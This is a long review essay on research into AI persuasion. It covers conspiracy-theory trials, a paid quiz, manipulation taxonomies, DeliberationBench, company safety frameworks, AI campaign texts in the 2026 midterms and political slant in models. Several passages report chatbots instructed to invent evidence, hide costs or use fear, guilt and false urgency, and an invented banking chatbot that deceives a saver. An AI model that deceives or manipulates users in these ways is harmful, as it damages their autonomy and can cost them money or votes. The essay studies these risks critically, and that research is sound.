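In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This reduced its effect when promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds, but hardly changed its effect when arguing against them. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model did not argue for it, and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory,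 its effect was 64 per cent as large as without the instruction.

GPT-5.2 behaved in much the same way without such an instruction. When it was told to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 per cent. Average belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The other three companies' models mostly followed the instruction to promote it.

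Truth therefore had a clear advantage only when the model's instructions or training gave it one. That should reassure someone who uses a carefully built chatbot, but a propagandist can leave out the instruction and pick a more compliant model. How well the instruction works also depends on how well the model can distinguish true claims from false ones, which is harder for new events than for the moon landing. As the British experiments showed, rewarding a model for persuasion alone can make it less accurate.

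Corrections after a conversation can give truth an advantage. After each conversation in favour of a conspiracy, participants read a statement that the AI might have lied, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. With the unguarded GPT-4o, belief fell by 19 points, to almost 6 points below its level before the conversation. These were ideal conditions, because the correction came at once and the second AI had a transcript of everything the first had said. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get such help. The experiments also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers had to correct every falsehood for ethical reasons.

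Persuasion towards truth may also have more effect on what people share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. Hearing the case for the theory had much less effect. The share who would publicly support it rose by about 9 points with Claude or Grok and 4 with Gemini, and each of these increases could be due to chance.

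The researchers think people are more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe, since spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. The same difference appeared among participants whose beliefs had not moved in the direction the AI argued for, which supports this explanation. If people behave this way with real posts, false beliefs from chatbots would spread less than true ones. But the post in the study was imaginary, so participants risked nothing, and people who are unsure about a theory may not be the ones who usually spread it.

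### A quiz with money at stake

Conspiracy theories are an unusual kind of claim, and participants lose nothing by being wrong about them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz in which correct answers earned money. Each of 888 people answered ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts. Some worked alone, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when people chose the answer they argued for.

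People chose the answer Claude recommended 88.6 per cent of the time when that answer was right and 45.7 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent. Part of each gap arises because many people would have chosen the right answer without any advice, so the proper comparison is with people who worked alone. Compared with them, people advised by Claude were more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones.

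Claude's lead over the human persuaders was larger for wrong answers (10.3 percentage points) than for right ones (3.5). This may be because human persuaders already got people to the right answer 85 per cent of the time, which left little room to do better, rather than because AI is especially good at deceiving people.

A later version of the paper adds an experiment in which people either chatted with DeepSeek v3 or worked alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that persuasiveness depends on the model as well as on whether it argues for the right answer. The DeepSeek experiment had no human persuaders, so DeepSeek can only be compared with people across two separate groups of participants.

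The quiz also offers some support for Stafford's view that people stop trusting an unreliable source. Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not. However, the participants knew that the advice might be wrong, and Claude misled them on about half the questions. A chatbot that is right about nearly everything and slanted on one subject would give people far less reason for suspicion. Its manner may also make them less wary. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a more conversational chatbot won more trust even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for checking its claims made users more sceptical.

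### Doubts about the measure

*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) argues that these trials measure success too narrowly. A trial typically records whether a person gives a different rating just after a conversation. In communication research, persuasion also includes what people do later, whether the new belief lasts, and whether they change how they look for information. Someone may lower their rating of a theory from 80 to 65 and go straight back to the websites and friends that support it.

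Wardle and colleagues also studied the published transcripts of the 2024 experiment and found that resistance was central among the people most invested in their theories. Some thought the chatbot was naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues say that researchers rarely ask beforehand what people think a chatbot is, how it gets its information, or whose interests it serves, so researchers may credit the arguments with an effect that comes from people's trust in the machine. Trying to persuade people who resist might also strengthen their beliefs, and an average effect would hide this.

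Random assignment means that participants' ideas about AI can't explain the average difference between the groups, but those ideas could still affect who changes their mind. In three pooled experiments with 2,594 people, belief fell more among those who trusted AI more, but the dialogues still reduced it by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. The two-month follow-up partly answers the complaint about short-term measures, but neither it nor the replications recorded what people read or whom they listened to afterwards. The trials therefore show that evidence can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but not that a debunking chatbot would leave a community with fewer false beliefs.

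### Truth and falsehood on equal terms

A fair test would separate the effect of a claim being true from the effect of the AI agreeing with the participant. Researchers could choose obscure claims, half of them true and half false, that people initially find equally plausible. Some of the true ones should sound like conspiracy theories, since governments and companies have sometimes kept real secrets. An AI would argue for each claim with some participants and against it with others. If people moved further towards the truth than towards falsehood, whether the AI was arguing for or against a claim, they would be responding to something that real evidence has and invented evidence lacks.

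To find out whether this carries over to ordinary life, some participants should also be free to search the web, talk to friends and consult a rival chatbot over several weeks. Stafford's argument implies that true beliefs would last better than false ones as people checked what they had heard. If both lasted equally well, his confidence that people correct false beliefs over time would look misplaced. The false claims would have to be harmless enough for researchers to leave uncorrected for that long, and participants would have to agree beforehand that some of what they heard might be false.

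Most chatbots are not instructed to deceive, so researchers also need to know how they affect the accuracy of people's beliefs by default. One experiment could randomly assign people to look into disputed claims they choose themselves, using an ordinary chatbot, a search engine or neither, and test how accurate their beliefs are a month later. The results for people who started out wrong would matter most, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its users might correct those who ask neutral questions but confirm the errors of those who don't.

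## How to tell manipulation from legitimate influence

A chatbot can move someone's opinion by ten points by giving good evidence, inventing statistics or frightening them. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o shifted belief about as far when it argued for a theory as when it argued against one. Researchers therefore can't tell from the size of a shift whether a chatbot manipulated anyone. They have to look at how the chatbot caused the shift, what effects the shift had, or whether the person had agreed to that kind of influence.

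### Three tests applied to one case

In an invented example, Dana has $10,000 in savings and asks a banking app's chatbot whether to invest it. The app's owner earns a commission on one share fund and has instructed the chatbot to recommend it. The chatbot correctly tells Dana that the fund has grown by 9 per cent a year for five years. It leaves out the commission and the fund's yearly fee of 2 per cent, and it makes up a claim that most people of Dana's age have already switched. Dana puts $6,000 into the fund. Three years later the fund has done well, and Dana is glad to have invested.

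A process test concerns how the chatbot changed Dana's mind. The chatbot fails this test because it hid costs that mattered to the decision and invented a claim that put social pressure on Dana. An auditor could reach that verdict on the day of the conversation, but would need more than the transcript, which doesn't mention the fee or the commission.

An outcome test classifies a conversation by its result, which could be a false belief, harm or later regret. Only the first applies to Dana, who is wrong about what the fund costs but has made money and regrets nothing. The same conversation would have left Dana poorer if the market had fallen, so a test based on harm depends partly on luck. Regret is an even weaker guide, because people who never discover they were deceived won't regret it.

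A consent test checks whether Dana agreed to this kind of influence. Dana asked for advice but got a sales pitch. The app's terms may mention that "partners" pay the company, but few people would call that real agreement. A stricter version checks whether Dana would have accepted the conversation after reading the chatbot's instructions. Even sincere consent can be too general to show that the influence was legitimate. Participants in the basic income study had agreed that they might encounter persuasive material, but they did not know which remarks were part of it.

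Suppose instead that the chatbot had disclosed the fee and the commission and made nothing up, and that Dana had still invested $6,000 and lost money when the fund collapsed. The chatbot would pass the process and consent tests despite the loss. A researcher who recorded only that Dana invested $6,000 could not tell the two conversations apart.

### A definition based on process

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) developed a test that classifies AI influence by how it works. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind. They use "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist, which excludes coercion by threats. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents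 information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves.

Deception is one form of manipulation, but manipulation doesn't have to involve a false belief. A chatbot that plays on someone's loneliness to keep them talking may say nothing untrue. Appeals to emotion aren't always manipulative, because feelings can be relevant to a decision. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many accounts treat secrecy as important, but others offer counterexamples.

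Influence can cause process harm, which is damage to a person's autonomy, and outcome harm, such as lost money or an injury. Manipulation always involves some process harm. Rational persuasion involves none, but it can still lead to outcome harm, as when someone takes good advice to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

The team recommends that developers pay more attention to the process of persuasion, partly because its outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Developers can also look for manipulative techniques in a model's replies before anyone acts on those replies. The paper lists features that can contribute to manipulation, including flattery, a humanlike manner, personalization, false expertise, cherry-picking and threats. Some of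 these can also serve honest persuasion. For example, tailoring an argument to someone's history of burnout may simply make it more relevant.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite solid research on exercise and also shame a client about their body. The same text could also be legitimate for an economist and manipulative for somebody else, because the paper's definition treats arguments full of jargon that the listener can't follow as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion.

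A chatbot that persuades people with a long list of true facts may still be benefiting from a mental shortcut, if the length of the list impresses them more than the facts do. A transcript can't show which impressed them more.

### Using manipulative techniques and succeeding with them

Some of the same researchers later ran nine experimental studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). They separately measured propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking with it.

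Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of them to read one-sided information on flip cards. Another third talked with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to argue for one side but not to deceive. The rest talked with a chatbot that also had instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.

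To measure propensity, the researchers used an autograder to search the replies for eight techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning another group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, sowing doubt about the user's own perceptions, and sowing doubt about the people and institutions around them. The autograder, which they had checked against human ratings, found at least one technique in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbot with manipulative instructions and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the chatbot that was only given a side to argue.

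The researchers measured efficacy by recording changes of opinion and offering participants chances to act, such as signing a petition or staking a bonus on their chosen fund. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, and participants learned this afterwards. The table covers people who initially disagreed with the position the cards or chatbot favoured.

| Subject | Switched sides after flip cards | After a chatbot with a side to argue | After a chatbot also told to manipulate |
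|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

*Percentages calculated from the numbers of participants in each group.*

On public policy, a model instructed to manipulate used manipulative techniques more than three times as often, but this made no clear difference to how many people switched. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses these techniques does not reliably predict how well they work, so developers need to measure both.

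That conclusion is sound for policy, but the instructions made the chatbot clearly more effective in three of the twelve comparisons across three subjects and four measures of belief and behaviour. Two of those three were about supplements and one was about investment. The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so the study can't show whether the model manipulated people more in the areas where the instructions worked.

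Akbulut and colleagues' efficacy measure also does not isolate manipulation. They call it "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds for good reasons. A conversation can explain an investment better than a set of cards can, and the researchers suggest this as a reason for the large effects in finance. The difference between the two chatbots' effects is a better measure of what manipulation adds.

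Conversations in which the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the direction it was promoting, while those in which it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources were associated with more. The researchers did not assign each technique separately, so a chatbot may have appealed to fear because the user was already resisting.

More seriously, the list of eight techniques leaves out made-up statistics and the selective use of true facts, except where these serve one of the listed techniques. Earlier experiments found that persuasive chatbots make many inaccurate claims, and that a model can promote conspiracy theories using mostly true statements. A model could therefore mislead people often and still have a low propensity score.

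Results also differed between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, and success in finance did not predict success in health. The low success in health may be due to the model's safeguards on medical topics, or to the supplement cards, which contained supposed reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive.

### Deliberation as a standard

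*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polling, a process many people consider legitimate, instead of looking for bad techniques. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions about their opinions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the same questions again. Advocates see the change in opinion as an indication of what the public would think if it had time to consider the subject properly.

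The researchers took 65 policy proposals on voting, taxes, benefits, energy and rules for AI chatbots from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, which had instructions to act as a discussion partner and not to persuade. The others chatted about travel.

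For each proposal, the researchers calculated how far average support moved during the conversations and how far it had moved in the original poll. For example, if deliberation had raised support from 5.0 to 5.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the chatbots raised it from 5.0 to 5.3, support would have moved in the same direction both times. They then tested whether proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the conversations.

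The researchers found the relationship on both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01), but not among people who had talked about travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed the policies said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although users liked some much more than others.

Deliberation in the polls also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the gap was essentially unchanged after the chatbot conversations. Individual opinions, which deliberation had brought closer together, became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though the increase was not clearly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with users more than a political opponent would, but they did not test this.

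Hewitt and colleagues interpret their main result as a sign that the models' influence is broadly beneficial. This goes further than the evidence, because the influence could still be harmful on some proposals even though the relationship is positive across many. The benchmark is a kind of outcome test, since it judges chatbots by the direction in which they move opinions, although Hewitt and colleagues call it procedural because nobody has to agree in advance on which way opinions should move. A chatbot that used lies to bring people to the same opinions as the citizens in the polls would score well. The researchers accept that the chatbots may change minds by quite different means, and they advise developers not to train models to score highly.

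Deliberation is also open to dispute as a standard. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing material, and no choice is free of bias. Hewitt and colleagues add that the method comes from Western liberal democracy, and that people from communitarian or Confucian traditions may not accept it as a neutral measure of good influence. Half of the topics come from a Meta-branded forum on chatbots, and Meta makes chatbots itself. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration.

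A chatbot might even do better than the citizens, for example by supplying an important fact that nobody at the poll knew, and the benchmark would count this improvement against it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences one by one, especially any that benefit the company behind the model. The benchmark can flag suspicious cases, but someone still has to read the conversations to decide whether the chatbot manipulated people.

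A more direct check would be to show participants the chatbot's instructions, a list of its false claims and the main facts it left out, and then ask for their opinion again. People who had changed their minds for good reasons should mostly keep their new opinion. If many went back to their old one, they had probably relied on something the chatbot hid or made up. The check would miss people who keep a belief after learning that its basis was false, so it would probably underestimate manipulation.

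### Where companies and the law draw the line

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a danger in its main safety framework. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the original threshold for the highest level of risk: content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept three other categories, including biological and chemical capabilities, but dropped persuasion because OpenAI said it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

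Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk. The blogger thought that society should respond to persuasion, but that this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, covers manipulation again. It defines the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI sets capability levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It prefers to monitor how people use a model after release, so it does not commit to any particular measurement of persuasion beforehand. Monitoring is a sensible way to find coordinated campaigns, but it does not measure how much a conversation changed anyone's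 mind.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold that the company calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google commits to assessing new frontier models against its thresholds before their first external release.

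Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold, using a study with 610 participants. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not clearly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. Google concluded that the model was below the threshold. Because the company bases this decision mainly on efficacy, a model can use manipulative techniques more often without coming closer to the threshold. That fits a threshold meant for severe harm, but it gives little weight to the process harm that the company's own researchers emphasise.

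In 2024, Anthropic published a measurement of how persuasive its models were. The 2025 versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set capability thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but none for persuasion.

European law also gives great weight to outcomes. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". A 2023 draft quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues also included a process test, which required the technique to impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Akbulut and colleagues write that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. OpenAI uses its framework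 as the code's public summary of how it assesses and reduces such risks, though the framework sets no capability levels for manipulation.

Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm, so it is difficult to demonstrate in experiments. They measure smaller losses instead, such as whether people give up part of a bonus, and someone must then judge whether the same influence would do serious damage elsewhere. The banking chatbot deceived Dana, but Dana made money, so this one conversation might not count as prohibited manipulation. A regulator could still argue that the same pitch, made to thousands of savers, was likely to do significant harm to some of them.

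## Effects on elections, public knowledge and the spread of opinion

The effect of AI persuasion on an election depends on how many voters have a persuasive conversation, how far it moves them, whether the change lasts until they vote, and what the other side does. Rival chatbots may cancel out each other's effects, and Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, expect even campaigns with little money to be able to afford them. The effects may also shrink as the public learns what chatbots can do. According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a warning before the conversation gives people some protection.

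The social effect could also be larger than the experiments suggest, because people pass on what they have learned and because millions of them use the same few models. A model's bias pushes all the voters who consult it in the same direction, whereas the biases of many different advisers would largely cancel out.

### An invented election

Suppose a million people will vote for either Adams or Baker, and Adams's campaign texts all of them a month before the election. One per cent reply and talk with a chatbot. Of every 100 who do, 5 switch from Baker to Adams, and 40 per cent of the switchers still prefer Adams on election day. (In the British experiments, about this share of the effect remained after a month.) The number of votes that change hands is:

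1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 200

Each switch gives Adams a vote and costs Baker one, so the margin changes by 400 votes, or 0.04 percentage points.

| Change to the assumptions | Net votes switched to Adams | Change in the margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.04 |
| 10 per cent reply | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| 10 in 100 switch | 400 | 0.08 |
| Nobody switches back | 500 | 0.1 |
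| All three of these together | 10,000 | 2 |
| Baker has an equally good chatbot and equal reach | 0 | 0 |
| Instead of texts, a popular chatbot gives slanted answers to 300,000 voters who ask about the race | 6,000 | 1.2 |

Combining the three favourable assumptions makes the effect fifty times as large, but they are unlikely to all be true at once. The people most willing to talk with Adams's chatbot may already support Adams, in which case it can't win their votes from another candidate. The slanted answers have a larger effect than the texts only because they reach thirty times as many people. The calculation also leaves out turnout. A supporter who votes only because of the chatbot adds one vote to the margin, while a voter who switches sides adds two.

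### Advertisements and text messages in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Deck also reports that 90 per cent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. This was still a small part of political advertising. AI-made advertisements had cost a total of $137 million by mid-October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), while advertisers on both sides had spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the previous two weeks.

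The true figure for AI is probably higher. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) explains that the researchers found the advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for AI visuals. These methods miss less obvious uses, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that over 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. In any case, this spending is poor evidence about conversational AI because viewers can't talk with an advertisement.

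Text messages are closer to what the experiments tested. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and a chatbot takes over if the voter answers. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, or about 1 per cent, responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

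Vector Political, a firm that sells this service, gave a higher figure in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. It said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. But it also reported only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, again about 1 per cent. These figures are consistent if the firm counts only the longer exchanges as conversations. In the campaign Tadepalli cites, 1.7 per cent replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those kept talking for an hour or more.

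These rates measure reach but not persuasion. Taylor won easily, but might have won without the texts. A campaign could measure the texts' effect by not texting a random tenth of its list and surveying both groups afterwards. Some campaigns also have other aims. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, said in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used the chatbots to help voters feel listened to.

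### The argument from polling errors

Tadepalli looks for evidence of AI persuasion in the election results. If AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, the side that sent most of them should have done better than the polls predicted. Republicans paid for most of the AI-made advertisements, but in key races it was Democrats who did better than the polls predicted, by about four points.

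Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, reports that Democrats beat their polling averages from the final three weeks by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998, and attributes most of that error to wrong guesses about who would vote. Among people in Morris's September and October polls who said they would definitely vote, Democrats led by 15.2 points, close to the 14 points by which they were on course to win the national House vote. Pollsters had reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote, and those who relied most on past voting seem to have made the largest errors.

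If Morris is right, the polling error is hardly evidence about persuasion, because pollsters would have misjudged turnout even if nobody had changed their mind. An error of that size could also easily hide a small Republican gain from AI. The argument would be weak even without this problem, because October polls already include anyone persuaded in August. Only late changes could make the result differ from the polls, and much else happens in the last weeks of a campaign. Nobody can observe the same election without AI, in which Republicans might have lost by more. Spending on advertisements also doesn't show which party gained from chatbots, since the group in Wisconsin was on the liberal side.

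The results are evidence against a very large late swing towards the side with more AI, but a shift of half a point would be too small to detect.

### Foreign influence operations

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT, including some run from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the company's first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread beyond the accounts that started them. Many of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

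This is good evidence that producing text cheaply does not bring an audience. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because the scale does not measure whether anyone changed their mind, and an operation that persuaded people in private messages could score low. The first report also came before the models that beat champion debaters, and OpenAI can detect only operations that use its own products.

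Similar doubts apply to domestic campaigns. Tadepalli mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts convinced anyone, but this is an impression rather than a measured result.

### Political knowledge

People also use chatbots to look things up. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election. About 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs before the vote. When asked about their sources of political information, only 9 per cent mentioned chatbots, while 54 per cent mentioned television.

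The team then randomly assigned 1,147 other people to use a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19). They rated true and false statements before and after their research. With either tool, people came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. The UK AI Security Institute, where most of the team works, concludes that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse". Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for those using a search engine.

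The trial found no difference between chatbots and search, but it did not establish that they are equally effective. Looking up information widened the gap between participants' belief in true and false statements by 0.26 on the trial's measure. Using a chatbot instead of search changed this by 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. This interval is wider than the range of differences the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

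In a further trial with 1,711 people, GPT-4o did no more damage to users' knowledge when the researchers told it to flatter them or to argue for one side. The researchers chose at random which side the persuasive version took, whereas a propagandist would argue for the same side every time. Shifts towards and away from the truth could therefore have cancelled out in the average, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with the experiments in which AI talked people into false beliefs.

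Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, also found little difference between ChatGPT and Google in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. Users of either tool learned more than people with no help. A chatbot built for one purpose may do better. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. BallotBot improved voters' answers to in-depth questions and reduced their overconfidence.

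These studies compared chatbots with search engines or a guide, but many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results. A voter who avoids chatbots may still read an answer from a similar model.

### Reducing polarisation

Johannes Walter, an economist at the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, used persuasive chatbots to bring people with opposing opinions closer together. In the first experiment in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), he asked 811 Americans how far the United States should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to win). Some then talked for up to six minutes with a version of GPT-4o that tried to move them towards 4, which meant keeping support at its current level.

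Polarisation, measured as distance from the middle option, fell by about 20 percentage points compared with a control group. The effect was similar for liberals and conservatives. It was still detectable a month later, when Walter questioned 70 per cent of the participants again in what looked like an unrelated survey.

However, the control chatbot was instructed to make participants feel validated and more confident in their opinion, so it was not neutral. If it did so, part of the gap between the groups came from the control group becoming more committed to their opinions, and the effect of the depolarising chatbot was smaller than 20 points.

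The second experiment, with 838 people, was about immigration. Some participants talked with the AI, some talked with a person who could earn a dollar for persuading them, and some read the same arguments as plain text. Polarisation fell by about 10 percentage points in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. People enjoyed the AI more, but none of the methods made them give more money to someone who disagreed with them.

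This experiment had no untreated group, and Walter had excluded everyone who started at the middle option. Some people give slightly different answers when asked twice. Without anyone at the middle to drift outwards, these random changes would make the group look more moderate, and they may account for part of the 10-point fall.

Walter's measure also treats the middle of the scale as the goal, although the best policy may not be there. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) avoids this problem by not trying to change people's positions. In the experiment, people argued with each other about politics while an AI suggested rewordings, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The suggestions improved the conversations and strengthened people's commitment to democratic reciprocity.

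### Slanted models

Several studies find that language models lean left politically. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 43 models on 46 policy questions from a large American election survey, telling them to answer as voters. Every model placed on the survey's scale came out on the Democratic side. But when asked to vote on bills as members of Congress, the models looked moderate on most party issues, so the size of the lean depends on the test. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested models with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. The models favoured left-leaning parties, and larger models did so more strongly. The models' answers also varied with the language of the question.

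Post-training seems to be a major source of this lean. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after post-training. The models were mostly near the political centre at first, but all three ended up close to Americans who call themselves strong Democrats. If companies use similar methods, users who switch to a competitor's chatbot may not get a different slant.

A slant in a model's answers does not necessarily change its users' opinions. In a preregistered experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position on average. Without that instruction, the researchers found no shift and could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful. By contrast, *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) describes an experiment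 by Fisher and colleagues in which people who used a politically biased model adopted opinions and made decisions that matched its bias. Both results could hold if a slant influences people only when it is strong enough to affect what the model argues for.

One conversation with an ordinary model therefore seems to have little political effect. Years of use might have a larger effect, and because the models share a slant, small effects would add up across users instead of cancelling out.

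### Sameness of opinion and writing

If chatbots share a slant, they could shift the average opinion without making people think more alike. Suppose opinions of a policy have a standard deviation (SD) of 28 points. If a chatbot moves everyone 4 points to the left, the average changes but the SD stays at 28. If it moves each person a tenth of the way towards its position, the SD falls to about 25. If it flatters users and moves each person a tenth further from the average, the SD rises to about 31. Researchers who report only the average shift can't tell these cases apart.

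The experiments provide little evidence that ordinary chatbots make opinions more alike. Walter's chatbot narrowed the range of opinions, but it had instructions to do so. When Aldahoul and colleagues gave the model no side to argue for, people did not move detectably towards its position. In the comparison with deliberative polls, the chatbot conversations did not bring opinions closer together either.

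People's writing could become more alike even if their opinions don't. In Zu's data, looking up information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5 per cent of users' requests in political conversations. If a thousand people who oppose a road ask the same model to draft a letter to the council, they may send much the same arguments, even if each had a different reason for objecting. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to write such letters alone, with one shared model or with several different ones. They would compare the range of arguments in the letters, and ask people their reasons before and after writing to see whether those became more alike too.

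### What monitoring would need to measure

Ordinary polls can't detect effects as small as these are likely to be. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of one percentage point between two polls, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each, even with perfectly representative samples. Mistakes about turnout like those of 2026 would still hide the change, and the polls wouldn't show what had caused it.

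Lists of AI-made content don't measure influence either. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) catalogues 112 entries, 58 of which misrepresented the actions or views of prominent politicians. Such a catalogue shows which tricks are in use, but to measure influence, researchers would also have to know how many people saw each item and whether they believed it.

Better monitoring would follow a large group of people, including some who rarely use chatbots, over several years. With their consent, researchers would link their survey answers to records of their chatbot conversations. Luettgau and colleagues say that such data are still extremely sparse. Auditors would also regularly ask the main models the same political questions in several languages, to detect when a company's update changes the answers for millions of users.

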